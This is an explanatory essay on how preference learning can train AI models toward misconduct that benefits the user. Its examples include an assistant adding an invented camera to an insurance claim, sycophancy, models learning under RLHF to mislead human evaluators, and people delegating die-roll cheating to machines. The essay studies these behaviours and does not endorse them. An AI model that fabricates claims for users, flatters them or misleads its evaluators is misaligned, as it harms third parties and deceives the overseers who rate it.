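# When users approve of AI misconduct that benefits them: a problem for learning from human preferences

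## How human ratings train a model, and which misconduct is at issue

Preference learning trains an AI model on people's judgements of which of its responses is better. Developers use it after a first stage in which a language model learns to predict text from a very large body of writing. After that stage the model is fluent, but it may still ignore an instruction, ramble or make things up. People then compare its responses, and further training makes the kind they favoured more likely. The gain can be large. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to OpenAI's GPT-3. Raters preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

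Training on human ratings assumes that the response people rate higher is the better one. That assumption looks least safe when the rater benefits from the model's misconduct and someone else is harmed. For example, an assistant that pads an insurance claim helps its user and harms the insurer. If users reward such misconduct, their ratings will train the model to do more of it, and the people harmed have no say in those ratings.

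### From a comparison to a trained model

In an invented case, a pipe bursts in a tenant's flat and ruins a laptop and a rug, together worth about $900. The tenant gives a chatbot these facts and asks for help with the insurance claim. The model writes two letters. The truthful letter claims $900 for the laptop and the rug. The inflated letter adds a camera that the tenant never mentioned and claims $2,400. A rater reads both letters and picks one.

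That pick yields one data point consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label, the same format that Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) gives for its human comparisons. The developer collects tens of thousands of these and fits a reward model to them. This second model takes a prompt and a response and predicts, as a single score, how highly raters would judge that response. Fitting pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's. The reward model then takes the raters' place, because having people judge every response in a long training run would be too expensive. The model being trained, known as the policy, answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

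Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and trained their reward model on some 33,000 prompts. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. The researchers then trained the policy on about 31,000 customer prompts that had no human labels, so the raters' choices influenced training far beyond the cases they looked at. The reward model received those choices without the reasons for them. If a rater picked the inflated letter, the label doesn't record whether the camera, the confident tone or the tidier paragraphs decided it.

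Human ratings are also not the only signal used in training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a weighted mixture of reward signals, including whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. Since *Constitutional AI*, developers have also used AI models to make some of the judgements. How much a fault in human ratings affects the finished model therefore depends partly on how much weight those ratings get.

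### Who does the rating

The raters in the original pipeline were paid annotators who worked from written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues screened candidates partly on agreement with the researchers' own judgements, with a soft cutoff at 75%, and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this "extension", meaning that the annotators apply the designers' judgement to more cases than the designers could handle themselves.

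The designers' instructions therefore matter a good deal. When OpenAI's annotators labeled training data, they put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations they reversed that order, and the instructions counted harm to institutions and the promotion of illegal activity as harms. An annotator could pick the inflated letter in good conscience under the training priority but should reject it under the evaluation instructions. Even the evaluation instructions, though, offered a tie-breaker that favors helpfulness. In borderline cases, annotators were to ask which output they would rather receive from an assistant trying to help them. This test puts the rater in the tenant's position and leaves out the insurer's interests.

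Public comparison sites are a second source of judgements, and the best known is Chatbot Arena (later LMArena). A visitor writes a prompt, gets answers from two unnamed models, and votes that A is better, B is better, the two tie, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes from the site's first months. The votes are used to rank models on a leaderboard, but they can also end up in training, because LMArena shares some of its data with model providers to help them improve their models. LMArena does not pay voters and considers this a strength, since people vote out of real interest in their own prompts.

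Ratings also come from buttons inside products. The user sees one response and may react to it, so the data show whether the user reacted but don't compare responses. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, used the heart emoji in Meta's chatbot. Users attach it to about one message in a thousand, so the researchers built a set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. They trained a reward model to predict the hearts and used its score alongside two others, for helpfulness and safety, that were based on annotators' judgements. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become too sycophantic.

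Whether raters wrote the prompt themselves matters more for user-favouring behaviour than whether they are paid. Here, self-rating means that the rater wrote the prompt, and independent rating means that someone else did. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) makes the same distinction between "author-coupled" and independent labelling. Arena votes and feedback buttons in products are self-rating by design, while paid rating can be either kind. OpenAI's annotators mostly judged responses to customers' prompts, although annotators had written about a fifth of the prompts used for the reward model. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai and colleagues, 2022), Anthropic had crowdworkers hold their own conversations with the model and choose between two responses at every turn. These workers mostly applied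 their own idea of "helpful", though the researchers did tell them that "lying isn't helpful".

Self-rating is still only a rough sign that the rater has something to gain. A crowdworker who invents a burst pipe gets no insurance payout, whereas a real tenant rating the response may be $1,500 better off. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that self-rating produces more sycophantic models because people favour answers that match what they already believe. It seems natural to expect a similar effect when answers serve raters' interests, but that needs separate evidence.

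### The misconduct at issue

From here on, "user-favouring misconduct" means dishonest, illegal or harmful behaviour by an AI model that benefits the user, leaves a third party (someone who neither asked for the response nor rates it) worse off, and is visible to the rater. The inflated letter meets all three conditions. The tenant stands to gain $1,500, the insurer and eventually its other customers pay, and anyone who has read the prompt can spot the camera in the letter.

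The closest match in the literature is a category from Gabriel and Keeling's chapter in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024). They argue that alignment involves four parties (the assistant, the user, the developer and society) and list six ways an assistant can wrongly favour one party at another's expense, including favouring the user at society's expense. Assistants, they write, should be "loyal but not too loyal". They also expect the risk to non-users to be greatest where the harm is diffuse. This fits insurance well, since no policyholder will notice the cost of one claim for a nonexistent camera.

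Their category depends on the word "disproportionately", and the one here needs a similar limit, because an act is not misconduct just because the user gains and someone else loses. Gabriel and Keeling grant that an assistant should presumably be somewhat partial to its user. A firm but truthful letter that gets the tenant the full $900 from a reluctant insurer costs the insurer money, but there is nothing wrong with it. It would be misconduct if it contained a lie. Other cases, such as a hard bargain or a selectively worded reference, are harder to classify, and people who draw the line differently will count different things as misconduct.

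Sycophancy is the best-studied related behaviour. Shapira and colleagues define it as a tendency to affirm a user's stance even when that conflicts with the facts or sound judgement. Suppose the tenant wrongly believes that the policy covers mould, and the model agrees. The tenant likes the answer but is misled and worse off for it. Unlike a user who has received an extra $1,500, the tenant has good reason to want the behaviour gone after finding out.

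Some work extends the term "sycophancy" to uncritical moral endorsement, which blurs the border between sycophancy and user-favouring misconduct. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In cases where the forum had voted that they were, 11 AI models said on average 51% of the time that the user was not at fault. These stories involve a wronged third party, but the model only reassures the user and does nothing to the other person itself, so the findings bear only indirectly on user-favouring misconduct.

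In other cases, raters approve because the model has fooled them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three minutes to check a model's answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program it had written. After RLHF the models were hardly more accurate, but evaluators accepted wrong outputs more often, by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. The evaluators earned more for correct verdicts ($3 against $1.50 on the reading task), so they had a financial incentive to catch errors and would have objected if they had noticed them.

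Misuse differs in that the user initiates it. If the tenant writes "add a camera I never owned", the user has asked for fraud and the model has complied. Ouyang and colleagues allowed this in their 2022 model, which would generate a dishonest response if the user asked for one. Developers have since put a lot of effort into refusals, and in May 2025 OpenAI described the safety tests that can block a launch as focused mostly on direct harms by a malicious user. But a filter on requests would not catch the tenant's original message, which only asked for help with a claim. The model added the camera unprompted.

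Of the three conditions, visibility determines which remedies could work. When raters miss things, developers can give them more time, better tools or expert help. The study by Wen and colleagues suggests why that should work, since the correct answers to its reading questions came from groups of three to five people working without a time limit. But the tenant who picks the inflated letter has missed nothing, and pointing out the camera would only show the tenant where the extra money comes from. Developers can remind raters who will pay that money, and some may change their minds, but this appeal to conscience depends on what the rater cares about.

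Whether misconduct is visible also depends on the rater. If the tenant had written only "help me claim for water damage", an independent annotator could not have known that the camera was invented. The misconduct in the same letter would then be hidden from the annotator but visible to the tenant.

### Three reactions behind one rating

A rater who picks the inflated letter may have wanted the extra money and chosen the letter because of the camera, which is actively preferring the misconduct. But the rater may equally have liked the letter's clearer layout and either skimmed past the camera or noticed it and not minded. That is a failure to penalise, and it seems to be common even where no one gains. Bai and colleagues report that their crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work, though a single click would have shown this. A third possibility arises only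 when one of the responses declines to do something. A tenant who asks for the camera and gets a polite refusal may mark it down out of annoyance, even though the same tenant might have been content with a truthful letter. This is penalising honest refusal, and Han and colleagues saw a version of it when their heart-emoji reward model sometimes scored valid refusals low.

These three rating patterns affect training differently. If raters actively prefer inflation, the learned reward for it rises, so the policy gains by inflating. If they fail to penalise it, inflation is neither rewarded nor discouraged in itself, but training can still reinforce it when it appears alongside things the raters liked. If they penalise refusals, the policy learns to comply when asked, which is a problem of misuse more than of unprompted fraud.

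Ordinary rating data mix these reactions with many other influences. Chen (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analyzed 29,347 rated responses from PRISM, a public dataset whose 1,396 participants had first stated which qualities they cared about. Among responses to the same prompt, length, formatting and refusal language tracked the ratings at least as closely as text-based measures of the qualities participants said they valued. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many annotations express no settled preference. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

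To isolate active preference, a study needs pairs of responses that match in length, tone and polish and differ only in the misconduct, such as the tenant's letter with and without the camera. If raters choose the inflated version well over half the time, they prefer it. An even split could mean that raters don't care or that two groups have opposite preferences, and researchers need repeated choices from the same people to tell which.

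## How a tilt in the ratings becomes a trained habit

Suppose a study with matched letters finds that raters mildly prefer the inflated letter, choosing it over the truthful one 60% of the time. A model trained on these choices could end up inflating 7% of its claims or 75%, rather than 60%, depending on how often it inflated claims beforehand and how hard training pushes it towards high rewards.

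Shapira and colleagues worked out the mathematics of this step for sycophancy. They consider prompts in which the user signals a false belief and track whether the response endorses it. No third party loses money in their setting, but their central theorem holds for any trait that researchers can score within fixed limits, including whether a response inflates the claim. Shapira and colleagues do not extend the theorem to user-favouring misconduct, and their experiments do not test that extension.

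### From choices to scores

Reward models commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Each response $y$ gets a score $r(y)$, and the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to another response $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y) - r(y'))}}$$

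Equal scores give a probability of 50%. The formula also works in reverse, since the score difference is the natural logarithm of the odds. If raters prefer the inflated letter 60% of the time, the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the score difference is about 0.405. A 90% preference corresponds to a difference of 2.20, and a 99% preference to 4.60, so the score difference grows much faster than the percentage as raters approach unanimity.

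Collecting more comparisons reduces random error, so the estimate settles closer to 0.405, not to zero. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about a different bias, in raters whose judgement shifts under stressful working conditions. Independent errors around a stable preference average out as the dataset grows, but a persistent shift in one direction does not. A shared financial interest would be a shift of that kind.

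### From scores to behaviour

Training then changes the policy so that it earns more reward. Left unchecked, it would drive the policy towards whatever the reward model happens to score highest, including odd responses that no rater ever saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting away from the base policy, meaning the model as it was before this stage. The policy $\pi$ that training aims for is the one that maximises

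$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The first term is the policy's average reward. KL, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the base policy. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure. A larger $\beta$ reduces the penalty for drift, so the policy moves further from the base policy to increase its reward. Many papers, including *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), instead multiply the penalty by $\beta$, so a large value means weak pressure. A $\beta$ of 5 in the notation of Shapira and colleagues would be 0.2 in that notation.

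The effect of $\beta$ also depends on the scale of the reward. As *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out, multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect as dividing the penalty by that constant. The examples below use Bradley-Terry units, in which a reward difference of 0.405 corresponds to a 60% preference.

The maximisation has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}$$

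The new policy's probability for each response is the base policy's probability multiplied by the weight $e^{\beta r(y)}$ and divided by $Z$, the average weight under the base policy, so that the probabilities add up to one. This raises the probability of high-reward responses and lowers that of low-reward ones. A response that the base policy would never produce stays at zero, so in this idealised picture optimisation can amplify an existing habit but cannot create a new one.

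Now let $g(y)$ be 1 if a letter inflates the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The average of $g$ is then the share of inflated letters. Under the new policy, that average equals the base policy's average of $g$ times the weight, divided by $Z$. Subtracting the old average gives Theorem 1 of Shapira and colleagues:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\!\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z}$$

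The covariance is positive when letters with the trait have a higher average weight than letters without it, and $Z$ is always positive. So a trait becomes more common exactly when it covaries positively with the exponential of the reward under the base policy. Inflation can therefore become more common even if raters only like something that tends to accompany it, such as a better layout.

For a yes-or-no trait, the covariance is the product of two factors. One is the difference in average weight between letters with and without the trait. The other is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of letters with the trait before training. This second factor is close to zero when the base policy almost never or almost always inflates claims, so training on the same ratings barely changes how often such a model inflates them.

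### The insurance claim in numbers

Suppose the base policy inflates 5% of its claims. Assume for simplicity that every inflated letter gets the same reward and every truthful letter gets a reward 0.405 lower. The weight $e^{\beta r}$ then multiplies the odds of inflation by $1.5^{\beta}$. At a $\beta$ of 1, the odds go from 5:95 to 7.5:95, a rate of about 7.3%. At a $\beta$ of 5, the multiplier is about 7.6 and the rate reaches 28.6%.

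If independent raters, who gain nothing from the camera, judged the same letters and preferred the inflated one only 30% of the time, the multiplier per unit of $\beta$ would be 30/70, or about 0.43. The same training procedure would then nearly eliminate the habit.

| Optimisation pressure ($\beta$) | Inflated claims if raters prefer inflation 60% of the time | Inflated claims if raters prefer it 30% of the time |
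|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 10.6% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 28.6% | 0.08% |
| 10 | 75.2% | 0.001% |

All of these percentages, including the 60% and the 30%, are invented to illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates of how actual tenants or annotators would vote. But a few conclusions don't depend on the particular numbers. Whether strong optimisation is harmful depends on what the raters prefer. At a $\beta$ of 5, it multiplies inflation almost sixfold if they favour it and nearly eliminates it if they don't. The starting rate also matters. If the base policy inflated only one claim in a thousand, the raters with a 60% preference would raise that to about 0.8% at a $\beta$ of 5. The effects of successive training rounds also accumulate. If a developer took the policy from a first round at $\beta = 5$ as the base for a second round with the same $\beta$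 and reward, the result would be the same as one round at $\beta = 10$, or 75%.

Mixing the two groups of raters reduces inflation only if independent raters make more than a third of the comparisons. A single reward model fitted to everyone's choices learns the pooled preference for inflation, which is 50% when the tenants make two thirds of the comparisons. If the tenants make a larger share, inflation spreads.

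### Why a majority does not settle the direction

The example assumed that every inflated letter gets the same reward. Real inflated letters get different rewards, so knowing that most raters prefer inflation is not enough to predict the effect of training.

Shapira and colleagues start with weak optimisation, where $\beta$ is close to zero and the change in a trait is roughly $\beta \times p(1-p)$ times the reward gap. The reward gap is the average reward of responses with the trait minus the average reward of responses without it. Their Theorem 2 states formally that if the covariance between the trait and the reward itself, averaged over prompts, is positive, some small amount of optimisation will make the trait more common. The approximation becomes less accurate fairly quickly as $\beta$ grows. In the insurance example, it gives a rise of 1.9 percentage points at a $\beta$ of 1, when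 the true rise is 2.3. At a $\beta$ of 5, it gives 9.6 points, when the true rise is 23.6.

To trace the reward gap back to the raters, the paper introduces a mixed-pair bias statistic. A mixed pair consists of one response with the trait and one without it, such as an inflated and a truthful letter. For every such pair, take the share of raters who prefer the inflated letter and convert it into log-odds. Then average over the pairs that the base policy would produce. Theorem 4 covers the case where the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the raters' preferences exactly: the reward gap is then positive if and only if this statistic is positive. (The proof shows that the two are in fact equal.)

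The average log-odds can be negative even when raters prefer the inflated letter in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten inflated letters add a plausible camera, and raters prefer these to the truthful letter 60% of the time. The other one in ten add a grand piano, and raters prefer these only 1% of the time. Overall, raters still prefer the inflated letter in 54% of comparisons. But the log-odds are +0.405 for each camera and −4.60 for each piano, so the weighted average is about −0.09. The reward gap is therefore negative, and very light training makes inflated claims rarer. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen however large the majority is, if the rare defeats are lopsided enough.

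That holds only for very light training. In the piano example, inflation declines when $\beta$ is below about 0.1, but it rises to 6.6% at a $\beta$ of 1 and 26.5% at 5. By then, training has eliminated the piano frauds but made the camera frauds more common. A few blatant frauds that everyone rejects can thus pull the average below zero without protecting anyone from plausible ones.

The reverse is also possible. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which the average favours the bad trait but a few good responses score very high. Suppose every inflated letter gets a reward of 1, nine in ten truthful letters get 0, and the tenth is so well argued that it gets 3. Inflated letters have the higher average, 1 against 0.3, and at a $\beta$ of 0.5 the inflation rate rises from 5% to 6%. At a $\beta$ of 2 it falls below 1%, because the policy now concentrates on the excellent truthful letters.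 Whether strong optimisation raises or lowers the inflation rate depends on which kind of letter gets the highest scores. Predicting this takes more than one overall preference rate. Studies would have to report how raters judged mild and blatant inflation separately, and how good the honest alternatives were.

Actual preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. The model requires the log-odds of preferring A to B plus the log-odds of preferring B to C to equal the log-odds of preferring A to C, and people often violate such rules. Theorem 5 bounds how far this misfit can lower the reward gap. If the fitted model's error on mixed pairs averages $\varepsilon$, and all the true and fitted win rates lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, then the reward gap is at least the bias statistic minus $\varepsilon / (\delta(1-\delta))$. With win rates between 10% and 90%, a bias of 0.405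 guarantees a positive reward gap only if the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points. With a larger error, the bias and the reward gap can have opposite signs. In the paper's example with four responses, the raters' average log-odds favour the trait by 0.316, but the fitted reward gap is −0.066.

### Picking the best of several drafts

Developers can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N drafts, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, notes that this method is simple and works with almost any model but can make matters worse when the reward model is flawed.

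Theorem 3 is the counterpart of Theorem 1 for this method. The weight on a response is now its reward quantile raised to the power N − 1, where the quantile is the share of base-policy responses that score no higher. A larger N puts more weight on the highest-scoring responses, so N now plays the role of $\beta$.

Best-of-16 uses only the ranking of the drafts, so a slight tilt can do as much damage as a strong one. If every inflated letter outscores every truthful letter, best-of-16 returns an inflated letter whenever at least one of the 16 drafts is inflated, which happens 56% of the time at a base rate of 5%. This is true whether raters preferred inflation 51% or 99% of the time. Under training with a drift penalty, by contrast, a 51% preference would raise the rate only from 5% to about 6% at a $\beta$ of 5. In practice, the scores of inflated and truthful letters overlap, so a narrow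 gap has less effect on best-of-16 than this calculation suggests.

### Tests on reward models and rating data

Shapira and colleagues tested whether three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, contain such gaps. They added pressure from a user to factual questions. In one prompt, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and suggests that the answer is yes. In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, the researchers generated 128 responses, half under an instruction to support the user and half under an instruction to put accuracy first, and compared the average rewards of the two groups.

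On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the responses that agreed with the user had the higher average reward. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly larger when the user challenged an earlier answer. On most prompts, the average reward favoured correcting the user, so light optimisation should make the model less sycophantic there. The overall effect also depends on the size of the reward gaps, which a count of prompts doesn't measure.

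The researchers next sorted the prompts by the sign of the gap and applied best-of-N selection to drafts from a different model. Sycophancy rose with N where the gap was positive and fell where it was negative, as the theory predicts. This is decent support, though the same reward model both sorted the prompts and chose the drafts, so a mismatch would have been surprising. They also found that an existing RLHF-trained model was more sycophantic than the model it was trained from. But they did not vary the reward used in that training, so the comparison cannot show that a reward gap caused the difference.

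A more serious weakness is that the two sets of responses may have differed in style. A model told to support the user probably sounds warmer and more confident, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for length or sentiment. Length alone can strongly affect a reward model's choices. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model built on DeBERTa, the same architecture as the smallest of the three. It did no better than chance at telling correct from incorrect maths answers of ordinary length, but it picked the correct answer at a high rate when that answer was padded. But they also found that sycophancy persisted across five reward models, including one that led a standard benchmark, so the problem is not limited to small, dated models.

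The theory is also idealised, since it assumes unlimited comparison data, a reward model that can represent any pattern of scores, and an optimiser that reaches the exact solution. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) calls the exponentially weighted policy an idealised form of the training developers do. Real training may stop short of that policy or exploit errors in the reward. The figures in the insurance example are best read as showing a direction and a rough order of growth, not as a forecast for any product.

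Tests on finished reward models also reveal little about the raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence because it examines the human choices themselves. It used an AI grader to rate how far responses in three public datasets validated the user's claims. The share of comparisons in which the preferred response was more validating exceeded the share in which it was less validating by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Ties in validation were the most common outcome in all three.

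Much of that tilt is harmless, since agreeing with a user who is right is correct. Cases where the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim are more revealing. In those cases, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data, and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple story that annotators generally prefer agreement and so teach models to flatter. They attribute part of the contrast to who was rating and what the setting required of them. That is consistent with the formulas, since the same optimiser would push in opposite directions on Arena votes and on Community Alignment. But the paired responses also differed in many other ways, and the margins measure agreement, not dishonesty for the user's benefit.

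### How a third party's loss drops out

None of these formulas contains a term for the insurer. The reward gap of 0.405 reflects how strongly raters favor the inflated letter, for whatever reason. If the insurer's loss doubled while the tenant's gain stayed at $1,500, tenants who did not care about the loss would make the same choices, and training would produce the same reward model and policy. The loss can affect the reward only if a rater cares about it or bears it.

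Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, provide a way to describe this. In economics, an externality is an effect of one person's choice on someone who had no say in it. They define the participation alignment externality of person $n$ on person $m$ as

$$\Gamma_{n,m} = U_m(\hat\theta) - U_m(\hat\theta_{-n})$$

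Here $U_m(\hat\theta)$ is how well off $m$ is under the model trained on everyone's ratings, and $U_m(\hat\theta_{-n})$ is how well off $m$ would be if the developer had left out $n$'s ratings. A negative value means that including $n$'s ratings made $m$ worse off. The comparison makes sense even if $m$ rated nothing, so $m$ can be the insurer.

They also prove a result about standard RLHF, in which developers pool all ratings without regard to who gave them. The trained model has the same effect on everyone's welfare as drawing one rater at random for each question and doing what that rater would choose. The proof assumes that people's preferences are a weighted sum of fixed features of the responses, and that the questions in training resemble those in use. It involves no base policy or adjustable $\beta$, but in the terms of Shapira and colleagues, it corresponds to a base policy that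 picks either letter half the time and a $\beta$ of 1, which turns a 60% preference into a 60% rate. Someone who never rates is never drawn, and so has no influence on the model, however much is at stake for them.

To apply the definition to the insurance case, suppose half the ratings come from tenants, who choose the inflated letter 60% of the time, and half from independent annotators, who choose it 30% of the time. The lottery then picks the inflated letter in 45% of cases, compared with 30% without the tenants. The tenants as a group therefore add 15 percentage points. Each inflated letter costs the insurer $1,500, so their externality on the insurer is −$225 per claim.

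Removing raters one at a time can completely hide this damage. If the only raters are a thousand tenants with identical preferences, leaving one out produces exactly the same model, so each tenant's externality on the insurer is zero even though the insurer still loses just as much. Wojtowicz and colleagues also define a marginal version, the effect on $m$ of giving slightly more weight to one person's answers to one question, and it is zero here for the same reason. When only beneficiaries rate, a developer has to compare the whole group with a different group of raters to see the damage.

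A negative externality is not necessarily misconduct, since firm but truthful letters also cost the insurer money. Adding honest annotators even creates a negative externality for the tenants who wanted the camera.

Letting the insurer rate would help only a little. If it supplied one rating in a hundred and always rejected inflation, the lottery would pick the inflated letter 59.4% of the time instead of 60%. A larger loss would hardly change this, because the insurer already rejects the inflated letter every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that in the worst case such a lottery serves the weak preferences of a majority and leaves a few people with strong ones much worse off. They did not generally find this pattern in four datasets, on kidney allocation, food donation, trolley problems and chatbot responses, though some annotators of chatbot responses came out worse off than if the model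 had chosen at random. The datasets cover only the people who made the choices, not people who never took part.

Developers could give absent parties' interests a fixed weight, but in ordinary preference learning those parties depend on the raters' conscience or fear of getting caught. A tenant who counted every dollar of the insurer's loss as heavily as a dollar of personal gain would have no net reason to prefer the camera. One who counted each dollar of that loss as ten cents would still see a net benefit of $1,350. We would have to observe real people to learn which tenant is more typical.

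## What people teach a machine when their own money is at stake

Researchers can imitate the tenant's situation in a laboratory with cash payments. A participant makes a choice that determines how a machine behaves, and the machine's behaviour changes what the participant earns. Several teams of economists and psychologists have run such experiments, though the sums were small and none of the teams trained a chatbot on ratings. Still, the participants' choices affected real money, whereas survey respondents only report what they would do or approve of.

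### Cheating at dice through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) used the die-roll task, a standard measure of dishonesty in behavioural economics. A participant sees a die roll, reports the number and earns the reported number in cents, whatever the roll was. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The extra 25 cents came from the researchers. Earlier studies found that behaviour in the task predicts fare-dodging on public transport and deceptive sales practices.

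In Study 1, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people in the United States to four conditions. One group reported their own rolls. The other three had a simple program report for them, and each group used a different method to instruct it.

| Condition | What the participant did | What counted as honest | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reporting | Reported each roll | Reports matched the rolls | about 95% |
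| Explicit rules | Wrote down which number to report for each possible roll | Rules matched the rolls | about 75% |
| Example data | Chose one of three datasets to train the program | Chose the dataset with accurate reports | about 50% |
| Goal | Set a seven-position dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | Chose the "maximize accuracy" end | about 15% |

Study 2 repeated this with 801 people, who could now choose between using the program and reporting for themselves. The researchers had expected the example data and the dial to attract more users than the explicit rules, but about half of the participants delegated in each condition. Honesty among those who delegated was almost the same as in Study 1. Even if people who choose to delegate are less honest to begin with, that cannot explain the results of Study 1, which assigned participants to methods at random.

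The 15% figure needs some care because only one of the seven dial positions counted as honest, so someone who turned the dial at random would have counted as dishonest six times out of seven. But random turning would have put only a sixth of the people counted as dishonest at the "maximize profit" end. The actual share was between a third and a half, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a press summary from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of sorting people into categories.

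### Choosing examples and rating responses

Of the four conditions, choosing example data is the most like preference learning. The participant looks at samples of behaviour and picks one, and the program generalises from it. The participant never has to describe the behaviour or give a reason, just as a rater can pick the inflated letter without mentioning the camera. The samples were also incomplete, with each dataset listing ten rolls but only five reports, because the researchers wanted to mimic how programmers look at only part of their data. A separate group mostly predicted correctly how a program trained on each dataset would behave, so the participants probably understood what they were choosing.

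Participants chose once and only for their own program, whereas a developer pools many people's ratings into a model that serves everyone. Participants also knew that the program would immediately act for them. A tenant rating an insurance letter is in a similar position with that letter, but may never think about how the rating affects later letters.

The 50% result does not show a preference for dishonest data. Two of the three datasets were dishonest, so people choosing at random would have picked a dishonest one two times in three. If the researchers had offered only the accurate dataset and the one in which every report was a 6, the accurate one would still have received about half the choices, even if everyone who had chosen the middle dataset had switched to the sixes. A reward model fitted to choices like these would not score dishonesty above accuracy, and might score it lower.

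The experiment does show that the penalty for dishonesty became much weaker. If raters rejected inflated letters 95% of the time, as often as the self-reporters stayed honest, training at a $\beta$ of 1 would cut a 5% inflation rate to about 0.3%. If they split evenly, the rate would stay at 5%. The dataset choices therefore look more like a failure to penalise misconduct than an active preference for it.

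In a supplementary experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how various human and machine agents had reported die rolls in the past, and let them choose one to report rolls on their behalf. Participants preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. Their choice resembles that of a user who compares two chatbots' past answers and keeps the chatbot that brings in more money. People may be more comfortable hiring an agent that already cheats than training one to cheat, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

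### Moral cost and deniability

Köbis and colleagues explain their results in terms of moral cost, the discomfort of seeing oneself as dishonest or being seen that way by others. Many people give up small gains to avoid it. The discomfort is weaker when someone can get the dishonest result without spelling it out. A participant who writes "if the roll is 1, report 6" has written down a lie, while one who turns a dial towards profit has only asked for more money and left the method to the machine. The dial gives the participant plausible deniability, which can ease their own conscience as well as satisfy an observer.

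One of their real-world examples resembles the tenant's letter. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission took action against Rytr, whose review-writing tool turned vague guidance from users into specific false claims. Like the tenant, who only asked for help with a claim, the users didn't have to request any particular lie.

The order of the four conditions fits this account, since people cheated more when they had to spell out less. The account fits less well with the fall in honesty from 95% to 75% under explicit rules, which offer no deniability. The researchers had not expected that fall. Delegation itself may make cheating easier, or people may find it easier to write a dishonest rule once, before any money has changed hands, than to misreport one roll after another. The researchers also asked participants about guilt and responsibility, but found no clear pattern in the answers. Deniability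 is therefore a reasonable inference from what people did, but nobody observed it directly.

The 95% is probably also higher than it would be in everyday life. Participants saw the rolls on a screen, so they could suspect that the researchers knew the true numbers. Köbis and colleagues note that people tend to be more honest in this version than when they roll a physical die in private.

If deniability does matter, raters have plenty of it in ordinary ratings. A tenant who picks the inflated letter can credit its layout or confident tone, and may sincerely believe that was the reason. Studies with matched letters remove this excuse. People might reject the camera when it is the only difference but still reward it when it comes with better prose, so a matched comparison could underestimate how much misconduct everyday ratings reinforce.

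### Written instructions and the agents who carried them out

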